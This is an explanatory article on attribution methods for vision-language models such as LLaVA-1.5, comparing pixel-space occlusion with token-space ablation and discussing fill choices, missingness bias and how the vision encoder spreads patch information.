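# Pixel-Space Occlusion and Token-Space Ablation in Vision-Language Models

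## How does an image reach the answer in a vision-language model?

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and some text, usually a question, and writes text in reply. Most join two networks. A vision encoder turns the image into a list of vectors, and a language model takes in those vectors along with the question and produces the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

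People who use a vision-language model often want to know which part of an image an answer depends on. A correct "yes" to "Is there a dog?" may depend on the dog itself or on the lead and food bowl. Researchers commonly test this by removing something and checking whether the answer changes. Pixel-space occlusion covers part of the image and runs the whole model again. Token-space ablation runs the vision encoder on the unaltered image, then removes some of the resulting vectors before they enter the language model. The two methods can give different results for the same image and answer because of how the model processes the image between the pixels and the language model's input.

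LLaVA-1.5, an open model introduced by Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, has about the simplest path from image to answer. It is far behind current models, but interpretability researchers keep returning to it. Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) chose it as their simple baseline in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models* because each image patch corresponds to exactly one vector in the language model's input.

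### From pixels to visual tokens

LLaVA-1.5 takes a square image, 336 pixels on a side. Photographs are rarely square, and published accounts differ on how they are made to fit. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes cropping them, while Schaumlöffel and colleagues describe padding them with a blank border. According to Hugging Face's documentation page *LLaVa* (2023), users should turn padding on to match the original implementation's outputs, so padding is probably the faithful choice. Anyone who draws a map over the image has to get this right, because cropping removes the photograph's edges and padding fills part of the grid with blank space.

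The encoder is a vision transformer, a design introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020). It cuts an image of height $H$ and width $W$ into square patches of side $P$, which gives $N = HW/P^2$ patches. Here $H = W = 336$ and $P = 14$, so there are $336^2/14^2 = 576$ patches in a 24 by 24 grid. Each patch holds 14 × 14 pixels in three colours, or 588 numbers. A linear map turns these into a vector of 1,024 numbers, and the encoder adds a position embedding, a learned vector that marks the patch's place in the grid. At this stage, each patch's vector depends only on that patch's pixels and position. The encoder also puts a class token, an extra vector that belongs to no patch, at the front of the list.

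The patch vectors then pass through the transformer's layers, 24 in a model of this size. Each layer has a self-attention step, which moves information between positions, and a small feed-forward network (an MLP), which processes each position separately. LLaVA-1.5 takes its image features from the second-to-last layer, which Hugging Face lists as the default, so every patch vector has been through 23 rounds of self-attention by that point.

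LLaVA-1.5 takes its image encoder from CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained on 400 million image-caption pairs in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. In each batch of 32,768 pairs, training matched images with their captions by making the vectors of matching pairs similar and pushing those of mismatched pairs apart. That comparison needs only one vector per image, which comes from the class token. LLaVA-style models instead use all 576 patch vectors, as *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (2024) points out. CLIP's training objective therefore did not directly reward the vector at a grid position for describing the patch at that position. The vector may still describe that patch, but this has to be tested experimentally.

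Next, the projector, a two-layer MLP, converts each encoder vector to the language model's input width, from 1,024 numbers to 5,120 in the version that *X-LLaVA* (2024) describes. It processes each vector separately, so 576 vectors go in, 576 come out in the same order, and no information passes between positions. The output vectors, called visual tokens, are the same length as word vectors but don't correspond to any words in the vocabulary.

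In the language model's input the system prompt comes first, then the visual tokens, then the user's question, an order that *LLaVA-Mini* (2025) sets out. The language model, called Vicuna, assigns a probability to every possible next token, picks one, appends it and repeats. For an answer $a$ of $L$ tokens, given visual tokens $H$ and a question $q$, the probability is a product, in the form that Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, gave for the original LLaVA:

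$$p(a \mid H, q) = \prod_{t=1}^{L} p(a_t \mid H, q, a_{<t})$$

where $a_{<t}$ stands for the answer tokens already written.

### Self-attention, and which positions can read which

Both the encoder and the language model are transformers, and in both of them self-attention is the only step that moves information from one position to another. The formula comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*. With the mask written out as a separate term, it is

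$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}} + M\right)V$$

Every position produces three vectors: a query (roughly, the kind of content to look up), a key (a description of the content available at that position) and a value (the content it will pass on). These are the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$. The product $QK^{\top}$ compares each query with each key. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of a key, stops the scores from growing with that length. The softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and each position receives the weighted average of the values. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) compares this to a memory searched by content, where the weights pick out the matching addresses and the output blends what they contain. The layer then adds this output to the position's existing vector, so the position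 keeps its old content.

The mask $M$ controls which positions can attend to which. Position $r$ can attend to position $c$ if the entry in row $r$ and column $c$ is 0, but not if it is minus infinity, because the softmax then gives position $c$ a weight of exactly zero.

In the vision encoder, $M$ is zero everywhere, so even the top-left and bottom-right patches can attend to each other in the first layer. In the language model, $M$ is causal. Every entry above the diagonal is minus infinity, so each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The first visual token therefore can't attend to any other visual token, while the 576th can attend to them all.

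The question comes after the image in the input, so the causal mask prevents visual tokens from attending to it at any layer of the language model. The encoder doesn't receive the question either. For a given image, the vectors at the 576 visual positions therefore don't depend on the question at any layer, and all question-specific computation happens at the positions after them.

The mask also gives researchers a tool. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, defined attention knockout: to stop position $r$ from reading position $c$ in a chosen layer, set

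$$M_{rc} = -\infty$$

in every attention head of that layer (a head is one of several copies of the attention step that run side by side). Their models were text-only. Given a prompt such as "Beats Music is owned by", they blocked the last position from reading the name of the company and watched the probability of "Apple". Across their test prompts, blocking the subject in the middle-to-upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%.

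Knockout has two side effects. First, the remaining positions get more weight, because the weights still have to add up to 1. If a position gives three others scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Blocking the first raises the other two to 0.73 and 0.27. Second, the blocked vector is still there, so other positions can read it and pass its content along, and the same position can read it in a layer without the block. That is a good reason to block several neighbouring layers together, as Geva and colleagues did, with nine at a time in one model and five in the other.

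### Two places to intervene

The whole path fits on one line:

$$\text{answer} = \mathrm{LM}\Big(\underbrace{\mathrm{projector}\big(\mathrm{encoder}(\overbrace{\text{image}}^{\text{(1) pixels}})\big)}_{\text{(2) visual tokens}},\ \text{question}\Big)$$

Let $x$ be the image, $z_i$ the encoder's output at grid position $i$, $h_i$ the visual token that the projector makes from $z_i$, and $H$ the full set of visual tokens. Pixel-space occlusion acts at (1) by replacing $x$ with an altered image $x'$ and rerunning the whole model. Token-space ablation acts at (2) by computing $H$ from the intact image, replacing some of the $h_i$, and rerunning only the language model. Attention knockout changes the computation inside the language model and leaves the image and visual tokens intact.

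| Quantity | Size in LLaVA-1.5 | What it can depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Patch $i$ of the image | 14 × 14 pixels | its own pixels |
| Encoder output $z_i$ | 1,024 numbers | all 576 patches |
| Visual token $h_i$ | 5,120 numbers (13B version) | all 576 patches, through $z_i$ |
| Language-model state at visual position $i$ | 5,120 numbers (13B version) | the system prompt and visual tokens 1 to $i$ |
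| Language-model state at the last position | 5,120 numbers (13B version) | the system prompt, all visual tokens, the question and any answer so far |

Skipping the encoder saves little computation because both procedures have to run the language model, which, according to Neo and colleagues, holds more than 95% of the parameters in the 7-billion-parameter version. The choice between (1) and (2) therefore depends mostly on what one wants to measure.

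### What an attribution map keeps track of

An attribution map gives each position in the image a score for how much the answer depends on it under a stated intervention. In the simplest version one picks a number $s$ that describes the answer, computes it on the intact input, removes position $i$, and computes it again. The map's value at $i$ is the drop:

$$A_i = s(\text{intact}) - s(\text{position } i \text{ removed})$$

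For LLaVA-1.5, this gives 576 values of $A_i$, which we can overlay on the image as a heat map. The definition of $A_i$ must specify how position $i$ is removed, because different methods give different values.

One choice of $s$ is the log-probability of a fixed answer. Liang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution*, write it for a single answer token as $\log P(T_t \mid T_{<t}, I)$, the log-probability of token $T_t$ given the image $I$ and the tokens before it. They fix both the token and the words before it to what the model wrote for the original image. Otherwise, the model might write a different sentence after the intervention, and the two log-probabilities would be for different answers. In long answers, grammar alone makes many words nearly certain, and those words give no information about the image.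 According to *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* (2025), the joint probability of the whole answer can include such irrelevant words, so the paper uses a log-likelihood ratio to select the visually relevant ones.

For yes-or-no questions there is a neater score, the margin. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) defines it at the first token of the answer as

$$\Delta = \log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no})$$

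and compares it between original images and versions with, for instance, the object blacked out. Above zero the model prefers "yes", below zero "no". The margin ignores any probability that drifts to some third word, such as "There", which would pull down $\log P(\text{yes})$ without making "no" any more attractive.

The crudest score is whether the answer flips. Neo and colleagues ask "Is there a [object] in this image?" and check whether "Yes" turns into "No" after they remove some visual tokens. Flips are easy to explain and to count over thousands of images, but they discard a lot of information. An invented example illustrates this. A photograph shows a dog on a sofa, the question is "Is there a dog?", and we hide first the dog's head and then its body as well.

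| Image | P(yes) | P(no) | log P(yes) | Margin | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.98 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 3.89 | Yes |
| Head hidden | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.51 | 0.41 | Yes |
| Head and body hidden | 0.45 | 0.55 | −0.80 | −0.20 | No |

Hiding the head lowers the margin by 3.48, about 85% of the total fall, but doesn't change the answer. Hiding the body as well lowers the margin by another 0.61, and the answer flips. Someone who counts flips would conclude that only the body mattered. So if one study occludes pixels and reports margins while another ablates tokens and reports flips, their maps could differ even if the two interventions had identical effects on the model.

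### What a visual token holds

Suppose we remove grid position $i$ from the same image, first as pixels and then as a token, and measure the effect with the same score. The two removals are not necessarily equivalent, even though the 576 patches match the 576 visual tokens one to one.

But the match is only in position. The visual token $h_i$ comes from $z_i$, which is the output of 23 layers in which position $i$ could read the whole image. Liang and colleagues note that, after the model has processed them, visual tokens carry information from neighbouring and global regions and are not independent local patches. The token over the dog's ear and a token over the sofa may each hold information about both objects.

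The architecture doesn't determine how much information patches exchange. Each layer adds to the vector at a position without erasing it, so a patch has a direct route to its own token. A trained encoder might use that route for nearly all of a patch's content, or it might spread the content widely across tokens. Experiments on vision transformers do find mixing between patches. Covering patch $i$ in the image can change all 576 visual tokens, whereas replacing the token $h_i$ leaves the other 575 unchanged, including any information they already picked up from patch $i$.

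## How is each attribution map made, and what replaces the removed part?

Both methods make a map by repeatedly removing a part, rerunning the model, and recording how far the answer's score falls. Pixel-space occlusion reruns the model from the image, while token-space ablation reruns it from the visual tokens. Both usually replace the removed part with something else, which can also affect the score.

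### Occlusion, step by step

As before, $x$ is the image, $q$ the question, $a$ the model's answer on the intact image, and $s$ the score.

1. Run the model on the intact image and record $s(x)$. Keep $a$ fixed from here on.
2. Choose a window, say a square of side $k$ pixels at position $j$. Write it as a mask $m_j$ that is 1 inside the square and 0 outside.
3. Fill the window from a second image $b$, which might be all black or a blurred copy of $x$:

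$$x'_j = x \odot (1 - m_j) + b \odot m_j$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel.

4. Send $x'_j$ through the encoder, the projector and the language model, with the same question and answer, and record $s(x'_j)$.
5. Store the drop $A_j = s(x) - s(x'_j)$.
6. Slide the window along by a fixed stride and go back to step 3, until the windows have covered the whole image. Where windows overlap, average their drops at each patch.

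Step 4 takes one pass through the model because the answer is fixed. The language model processes the question and answer together and outputs a probability for each answer token, without generating new text.

### Ablation, step by step

1. Run the encoder and projector once on the intact image and keep the visual tokens $H = (h_1, \dots, h_{576})$.
2. Run the language model on $H$ and $q$, and record $s(H)$ for the answer $a$.
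3. Choose a set $S$ of positions: one token, a block, or all the tokens over an object.
4. Build a new list $H'$ with a replacement vector $r$ at those positions:

$$h'_i = \begin{cases} r & \text{if } i \in S \\ h_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

5. Run the language model on $H'$ with the same question and answer, and store $A_S = s(H) - s(H')$.
6. Go back to the intact $H$ and take the next set.

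### What the two loops cost

For a full map of LLaVA-1.5's grid, the counts are as follows, with one extra pass in each case for the intact image.

| Procedure | Encoder passes | Language-model passes | Visual tokens changed per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, one patch at a time | 577 | 577 | up to 576 |
| Ablation, one token at a time | 1 | 577 | 1 |
| Occlusion, 56-pixel window, stride 28 | 122 | 122 | up to 576 |

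Ablation saves 576 encoder passes, but it could save more computation inside the language model, which is larger than the encoder. Because of the causal mask, changing visual token 300 has no effect on the states at earlier positions, so a program can keep those states and recompute only from token 300 onwards. Averaged over the grid, this roughly halves the work on the visual tokens. Occlusion can't reuse states this way, because covering any patch may change every visual token, including the first.

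A larger window moved in larger steps needs fewer model runs but gives a coarser map. On a 336-pixel image, a 56-pixel window covers 4 × 4 patches, and a stride of 28 pixels gives 11 positions across and 11 down, so the map takes 121 runs instead of the 576 needed to hide each patch separately. Hiding single patches gives a finer map, but neighbouring patches often show much the same thing, so hiding one of them barely changes the output. Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, tested patch rankings on a vision transformer that sorts photographs into ten classes. They removed each photograph's patches, most important first, and tracked the probability of the right class. A good ranking makes the probability fall quickly, so a lower average is better. Ranking patches by the effect of removing each one alone gave an average of 0.917, hardly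 better than the 0.951 for a random order. Their own method, which takes account of many combinations of patches, reached 0.691.

The occlusion window's alignment with the patch grid also affects the map. A 14-pixel window aligned with the grid covers one patch, but if it is shifted by 7 pixels in both directions, it covers a quarter of each of four patches, and its score can't be assigned to any one of them. To compare an occlusion map with a token map, the windows should follow the patch borders after the model's own resizing.

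### Choosing what to hide

Cui, Yao and colleagues (2025) used the plain sliding square on recent models in *Evaluating Large Language Models on Multimodal Chemistry Olympiad Exams*. They collected 473 multiple-choice questions with pictures from US olympiad papers to test whether asking a model to reason step by step changes which parts of the picture its answer depends on. They slid a black 56-pixel square over each picture with a stride of 28 and recorded the drop in the log-probability of the chosen option. Negative drops also count, since they mark places where covering the picture makes the model more confident. On one question about the three-dimensional arrangement of a molecule, the model answered wrongly when asked for a bare answer, and the map centred on a single methyl group. With step-by-step reasoning, it answered correctly, and the map spread over several of the groups around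 the central atom.

The pictures from the local exams averaged 1,234 by 630 pixels. At that size, a full sweep takes about 900 runs and the square covers 0.4% of the picture. The same square would cover 2.8% of LLaVA-1.5's input, so a window size in pixels means little without the size of the image. The black fill is also an odd choice because exam diagrams are mostly black lines on white paper. A white square would erase the lines it covers, but a black one adds a new shape, so a large drop may come from the hidden bond or from the new black shape beside the other bonds.

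An alternative to sliding a window is to search for the best mask directly, which is the approach of *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* The mask $M$ gives every pixel a number between 0 and 1, where 1 keeps the pixel of the image $I$ and 0 swaps in the pixel of a baseline image $\tilde I$:

$$\Phi(M) = I \odot M + \tilde I \odot (1 - M)$$

Gradient descent then looks for the mask that minimises

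$$f(\Phi(M)) - f(\Phi(1 - M)) + g(M)$$

Here $f$ is the log-probability of the words in the answer that depend on the image. The selected region is where $M$ is low. The first term is small when the answer becomes unlikely without that region, and the second rewards a region that can support the answer by itself. The penalty $g$ keeps the region small and smooth; otherwise the best mask would select the whole image.

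This takes 7.4 seconds per sample. Using separate masks for the two goals mostly gave slightly better scores but took 19.1 seconds. The method needs gradients, so it works only on models whose weights are available. It is also sensitive to its settings. For example, $g$ includes a term that steadies the early steps of the search, and multiplying that term's weight by ten raised the deletion score from 0.366 to 0.514 on one benchmark. The deletion score measures how much of the answer's probability survives, on average, as the top-ranked pixels are removed, so lower is better.

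EAGLE, a method from Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, needs only the model's output probabilities. It cuts the image into superpixels, which are irregular regions of similar colour, and ranks them by a greedy search. For a set of regions $S$ out of all regions $V$, and answer tokens $y_t$, it computes

$$F(S) = \sum_t p(y_t \mid S) + \sum_t \big(1 - p(y_t \mid V \setminus S)\big)$$

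The left-hand sum is the insight score, which is high when $S$ alone is enough for the answer. The other is the necessity score, which is high when the answer becomes unlikely without $S$. With 64 regions, the search tries each one alone and keeps the best, then tries each of the other 63 together with it, and so on. This takes $64 + 63 + \dots + 1 = 2{,}080$ evaluations, or $\tfrac12 n^2 + \tfrac12 n$ for $n$ regions. The same search over 576 patches would take 166,176 evaluations, which explains why EAGLE uses superpixels.

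On image captions from LLaVA-1.5, EAGLE took 258 seconds per image and used 16 GB of graphics memory, while an optimised-mask method took 36 seconds and used 48 GB. In a test on Qwen2.5-VL, a newer model, splitting the image into 64 regions instead of 36 tripled the number of evaluations but raised the insertion score only from 0.687 to 0.701 and hardly changed the deletion score. The insertion score measures how fast the answer's probability recovers as regions are restored in ranked order.

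The reason for testing sets of regions at all is that evidence can be redundant. Suppose a photograph shows two dogs and the question is "Is there a dog?" Hiding either dog leaves the answer at "yes", so both get a score near zero, and the map suggests that the answer depends on neither. Shapley values, which come from game theory, deal with this by averaging a region's effect over all the combinations of other regions that might be visible. In the notation of Covert and colleagues, with $d$ regions and $v(s)$ the model's score when only the regions in $s$ are visible, region $i$ gets

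$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d} \sum_{s:\, i \notin s} \binom{d-1}{|s|}^{-1} \big( v(s \cup \{i\}) - v(s) \big)$$

Suppose the score $v$ is 1 if at least one of two dogs is visible and 0 if neither is. Adding one dog to an empty scene raises the score by 1, and adding it to a scene with the other dog raises it by 0. The average is 0.5, so each dog gets half the credit.

Testing every combination of $d$ regions takes $2^d$ runs. Segmenting the image into objects and treating each object as one region can keep this feasible, since ten objects need 1,024 runs. For a transformer with 196 patches, Covert and colleagues found that KernelSHAP, a standard sampling method, needed more than 100,000 samples to converge for a single image. Masking whole objects avoids that much computation, but the map can then assign importance only to things the segmentation has outlined, so it can't show that the answer depends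 on a shadow or a patch of grass that was left out.

### What to paint over the pixels

It helps to say what a perfect removal would do. Write $x_s$ for the visible part of the image. Ideally the score after removal would be the average over all the images that could have contained that visible part:

$$v(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[ f(\mathbf{x}) \mid \mathbf{x}_s = x_s \big]$$

This is the target that Covert and colleagues use. Filling the patch with a single colour doesn't achieve it, because the encoder processes the fill like any other pixels. A black patch gets a vector and a position embedding, and the other 575 patches can attend to it. The drop $A_j$ therefore reflects both the loss of the original content and the addition of a black square.

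The second effect is sometimes visible in the model's answer. In one example from Chen and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL wrongly answered that a photograph contained no truck. After they covered the region that their method identified as the cause of the error, the model answered that there was a truck and added that it was partly hidden by "a large black shape that appears to be edited into the photo".

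Black is the most common fill, perhaps because zeros seem neutral. But image processors usually subtract an average colour before the encoder, so that average ends up near zero and black does not. Black also fails where the image is already dark, since a black square over a black dog changes very little. *Noise-Free Explanation for Driving Action Prediction* (Zhu, Wulff and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar problem in a related method that compares the image with an all-black one. That method can't register black objects, which is a serious flaw in driving because many cars are black.

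Blurring avoids the hard-edged square but preserves some information. A blurred red sofa is still red, so blurring it would understate its importance for the question "What colour is the sofa?" Random noise removes both colour and shape but adds a texture that photographs seldom contain.

Inpainting uses a generative model to fill the hole with plausible content. In principle it comes closest to the formula above, especially if one averages the scores over several fills, which takes several times as much compute. But the fill also reflects the generator's biases. If there is a lead on one side of the hole and a food bowl on the other, the generator may well paint in a dog, and the map would then show the original dog as unimportant.

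*Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* directly compares three baselines for its optimised masks, using LLaVA-1.5 and three sets of questions about images. Each cell gives the deletion score (lower is better), then the insertion score (higher is better).

| Question set | Blurred baseline | Blank baseline | Noise baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMVP | 0.366 / 0.811 | 0.407 / 0.644 | 0.381 / 0.696 |
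| MMStar | 0.292 / 0.953 | 0.317 / 0.805 | 0.295 / 0.838 |
| CV-Bench | 0.402 / 0.965 | 0.403 / 0.837 | 0.392 / 0.884 |

Blur does best on insertion, by 0.08 to 0.17. The three fills are close on deletion, and noise does best on CV-Bench. Some of the insertion gap may come from the test itself, which puts pixels back into a baseline image. If that baseline is blurred, a mask tuned on blurred images has an advantage. These results support using blur for this method, but they don't show that blur is the most neutral fill in general.

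### Missingness bias

The best-known evidence that fills can mislead comes from image classifiers. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), Jain, Salman and colleagues removed more and more 16-pixel patches from 10,000 photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection sorted into labelled classes. They removed the patches in random order, most eye-catching first, or least eye-catching first. They painted the patches black for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, because it slides small filters over the image and can't work with a hole in it. For ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size, they left the patches out of the input.

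The ResNet's predictions shifted towards a few classes, such as crossword puzzle, maze and carton, whatever the photograph showed. It labelled a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling depending on which patches were black, apparently because it was classifying the pattern of black squares. When a quarter of the image was removed, the ResNet's changed predictions were mostly far from the original class, while the transformer's stayed close to it.

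This bias also affects attribution maps. LIME, a widely used attribution method, repeatedly masks random regions of an image and fits a weight to each region. Jain and colleagues ran it with eight different fill colours. For the ResNet, the top regions under one colour agreed with those under another barely more than random lists would.

The main comparison changes both the network and the way of removing patches. A follow-up in the same paper separates the two by painting patches black for the transformer too. The transformer did much better than the ResNet even with black patches, and better still with the patches left out. This is mildly encouraging for LLaVA-1.5, whose encoder is also a vision transformer. But these were small classifiers trained on ImageNet labels, so the size of the effect could be quite different for a CLIP encoder and a written answer.

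Much of the bias seems to arise because the ResNet was not trained on images with missing patches. Retraining it on images with half of the patches blacked out largely removed the bias. Other flat colours and random noise gave much the same results as black, and blur reduced the bias without removing it. Jain and colleagues could still roughly guess the class of a fully blurred photograph, so part of blur's advantage comes from the class information it leaves in the image.

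The amount of the image hidden also matters. Covert and colleagues compared several ways of removing patches from a vision transformer, including zeroed pixels, zeroed patch vectors, random patches from other images and masked attention. With less than a quarter of the patches missing, most methods kept the predictions close to those on the full image. With more missing, the predictions moved further from those on the full image unless the researchers had fine-tuned the model on partly hidden images, and a map made that way describes the fine-tuned copy. Hiding a single small window removes well under a quarter of the image. EAGLE's search hides far more because it starts with only one of 64 regions visible, and computing Shapley values hides half of the other regions on average.

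### Leaving a patch out before the encoder

Jain and colleagues call their method "dropping tokens", which sounds like token-space ablation but isn't. They drop a patch's vector after it has received its position embedding and before the first self-attention layer. In LLaVA-1.5, the two operations would be

$$\mathrm{projector}(\mathrm{encoder}(x_{\setminus i})) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathrm{projector}(\mathrm{encoder}(x))_{\setminus i}$$

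where $\setminus i$ means "without position $i$". Both give the language model 575 visual tokens. On the left, the encoder computes all of them without ever having had patch $i$. On the right, it computes them from the full image, so they keep whatever they picked up from patch $i$.

So dropping a patch at the encoder's input is a form of occlusion. It removes the same pixels as a black square and also needs a new encoder pass for each patch, but it leaves no square for the other patches to attend to. It would suit LLaVA-1.5 well, with two reservations. First, CLIP was trained on complete images, so an input with missing patches is still unlike its training data. Second, the remaining patches keep their position embeddings, which preserve the outline of the gap. Covert and colleagues mention that a retrained model can exploit the shape and position of a removed object, and a dog-shaped gap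 is fairly strong evidence that the object was a dog.

### What to put in place of a token

The language model's input allows more options, because a transformer accepts a sequence of any length. These options differ in how they affect the vector's norm, the numbering of positions, and the information that other positions can get from the ablated position through attention.

| Method | Norm | Positions | What others can read there |
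|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | zero at the input, not afterwards | unchanged | nothing in the first layer |
| Average token | usually smaller than a real token's | unchanged | a general impression of the image or dataset |
| Dropping the token | no vector | later tokens move up by one | nothing |
| Masking attention to it in every layer | unchanged | unchanged | nothing |

A visual token replaced with zeros still affects attention in Vicuna. In the first layer, the zero vector produces a zero query, key and value. The zero key gives it an attention score of 0, which still becomes a positive weight after the softmax, so it reduces the weight on other positions while contributing a value of zero. Its zero query scores all the positions it can attend to equally, so it receives a plain average of their values. The layer adds that average to the zero vector, so from the second layer on, the position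 contains a mixture of information from the system prompt and earlier visual tokens, possibly including some from the same object.

An average token is more like an ordinary input, but it is usually shorter because vectors pointing in different directions partly cancel. For example, the average of two perpendicular vectors of length 1 has length 0.71. Which images the average is taken over matters more than its length. If a dog fills half of the photograph, averaging that photograph's own tokens keeps a lot of information about the dog. Averaging over many unrelated images avoids this.

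Dropping a token puts nothing in its place, but it shifts the position numbers of the tokens after it. LLaVA-1.5 passes its grid to the language model as one list, row by row, so a patch and the one directly below it are 24 places apart. Dropping a token between them makes that 23. This is probably harmless for a single token, but dropping a whole object scrambles the layout somewhat. Letting the remaining tokens keep their original position numbers avoids the problem. The result is then exactly the same as masking attention to the dropped token everywhere, since other positions can only read it through attention. Attention knockout in only some of the layers removes the token less completely.

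Che, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared ways of replacing visual tokens in *EAZY*, a study on removing hallucinated objects, which are things that a model mentions although they aren't in the picture. Their dataset, Hall-COCO, has 200 photographs that reliably produce such mistakes. For each hallucinated object, they found the five visual tokens that the object's word attended to most, replaced them in one of four ways, and had the model describe the photograph again.

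| Replacement | Hallucinated objects removed | Images left without any |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 74.17% | 68.27% |
| Average of the image's tokens | 66.67% | 55.17% |
| Randomly chosen visual token | 63.33% | 58.56% |
| Neighbouring token | 61.25% | 55.17% |

All four replacements removed most of the hallucinated objects, so removing the original tokens evidently mattered more than what replaced them. Zeros did best on both measures. The order of the other three is less certain. A random token beat the average token on whole images but not on objects. The percentages in the middle column fit a total of 240 objects, in which case only 13 objects separate the average token from the neighbour. Still, the neighbour's last place makes sense, since a neighbouring token often represents the same thing.

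A replacement vector that removes more objects from the descriptions may not be better for attribution, because it might remove them only by disturbing the language model more. Che and colleagues partly address this concern for zeros, since zeroing left most real objects in the descriptions. Someone making a map can check for this by running the ablation twice, once with zeros and once with an average token from other images, and seeing which high scores stay high in both runs.

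## How far does the vision encoder spread a patch's information?

In an image of a dog on a sofa, the vector for a patch over the dog's ear starts out with only that patch's pixels and position. Each of the 23 layers that follow lets information about the ear move to other positions and information from elsewhere reach the ear's position.

### What a patch keeps and what others copy

Researchers call the running vector at a position its residual stream. Lu, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Artifacts and Attention Sinks*, write one encoder layer as two additions:

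$$X^{(\ell+1/2)} = X^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{ATTN}\big(\mathrm{LN}_1(X^{(\ell)})\big)$$

$$X^{(\ell+1)} = X^{(\ell+1/2)} + \mathrm{MLP}\big(\mathrm{LN}_2(X^{(\ell+1/2)})\big)$$

Each row of $X$ is one position, and LN (layer normalisation) rescales every row to a standard size. The first term on the right of each line carries the old vector forward, but the ear's content may not survive. A later layer can add an opposite vector that cancels it, or a vector so long that the ear's contribution becomes tiny once LN rescales the sum.

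In the attention step, other positions copy part of the information in the ear patch's vector. CLIP's large encoder has 16 attention heads, and each passes on 64 numbers computed from the vector's 1,024. One head might pass on something like "brown fur" and another something like "part of an animal".

In the first layer, patches can copy little from each other except colours and edges. A few layers later, the ear's vector may also hold content from the rest of the head, so a patch that attends to it then can copy information that identifies the dog. Information from the ear can also reach a patch indirectly over several layers. A sofa patch that gives the ear almost no weight may still attend to the dog's back, which has already copied from the ear.

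Linear probes give some idea of how much trained encoders use this freedom. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's vectors to test what information can be decoded from them. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) reports several probes of DINOv2, an encoder that Meta trained on images without captions. Using the output at one randomly chosen ordinary patch, a probe identified the correct class among ImageNet's 1,000 in 65.8% of cases, compared with 86.0% using the class token. Some of those patches lay on the object, but 65.8% is still high for one small square. The same kind of probe identified car models only 10.8% of the time, so fine detail seems to spread less, or at least in a form that is harder to decode. Ordinary patches also kept much of their local content, as a probe recovered a patch's exact place in the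 grid 41.7% of the time.

### Cutting a part off from the rest of the image

In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) directly blocked the exchange of information between patches. They studied parts of objects, such as a cat's tail, because a part is often hard to recognise without the whole. Their test set has 567 images and 2,840 outlined part regions, covering people and six kinds of animal. Each image shows one instance of its main object, which fills at least a fifth of the picture. They dropped images where the model still mentioned the object after they had masked it. They tested two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 and two related models, BakLLaVA and TinyLLaVA, all with CLIP encoders.

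To measure whether a region's visual positions represented "tail", they used the logit lens, which applies the language model's output layer to a state partway through the network and ranks the words in the vocabulary. For a vocabulary of size $|V|$, each patch scores

$$r = 1 - \frac{\log(\text{rank of the part's name})}{\log |V|}$$

and the region gets its best patch's score. With Vicuna's 32,000 tokens, third place gives 0.89 and hundredth place 0.56. With nothing blocked, the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 averaged between 0.82 for people and 0.92 for cows.

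They then applied attention knockout. In the encoder, they blocked attention in both directions between the part's patches and all other patches. In the language model, they stopped the part's positions from attending to earlier patches outside the part. The part's own patches could still attend to one another.

| Where attention is blocked | What the part's positions can draw on | Score in the 13B model |
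|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | the whole image, in both networks | 0.82 to 0.92, depending on the class |
| Language model only | the whole image, in the encoder | slightly lower |
| Both | the part alone | far lower |
| Encoder only | the part alone in the encoder, then earlier visual tokens | much nearer the top row than the "both" row |

Blocking only the language model has little effect because the encoder has already put the context into the part's tokens. The token for a cat's tail, for example, enters the language model with enough information about the cat to be recognisable. Blocking both networks leaves the model with an isolated piece of fur, and most parts become hard to identify, though a person's leg is hardly affected. When Takishita and colleagues blocked only the encoder, the tail's tokens arrived without context, but the tokens for the rest of the cat were still in the input,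 so the language model's attention could copy "cat" from them to the tail's positions. The extent of the recovery is rather surprising, because the causal mask limits this copying to information from patches earlier in the list, meaning higher up or further left in the same row. The 7-billion-parameter models recovered less.

The repair also depends on which encoder layers lose their mixing. Blocking mixing in the last six of the 24 layers made almost no difference to the 13B model. Blocking it in the last 12 and then the last 18 brought scores down towards the level for all 24. The mixing that the language model can't replace therefore probably happens in layers 7 to 18, since keeping only the first six layers' mixing seems hardly better than keeping none. Takishita and colleagues instead conclude that the first six layers do visual work that the language model can't replace.

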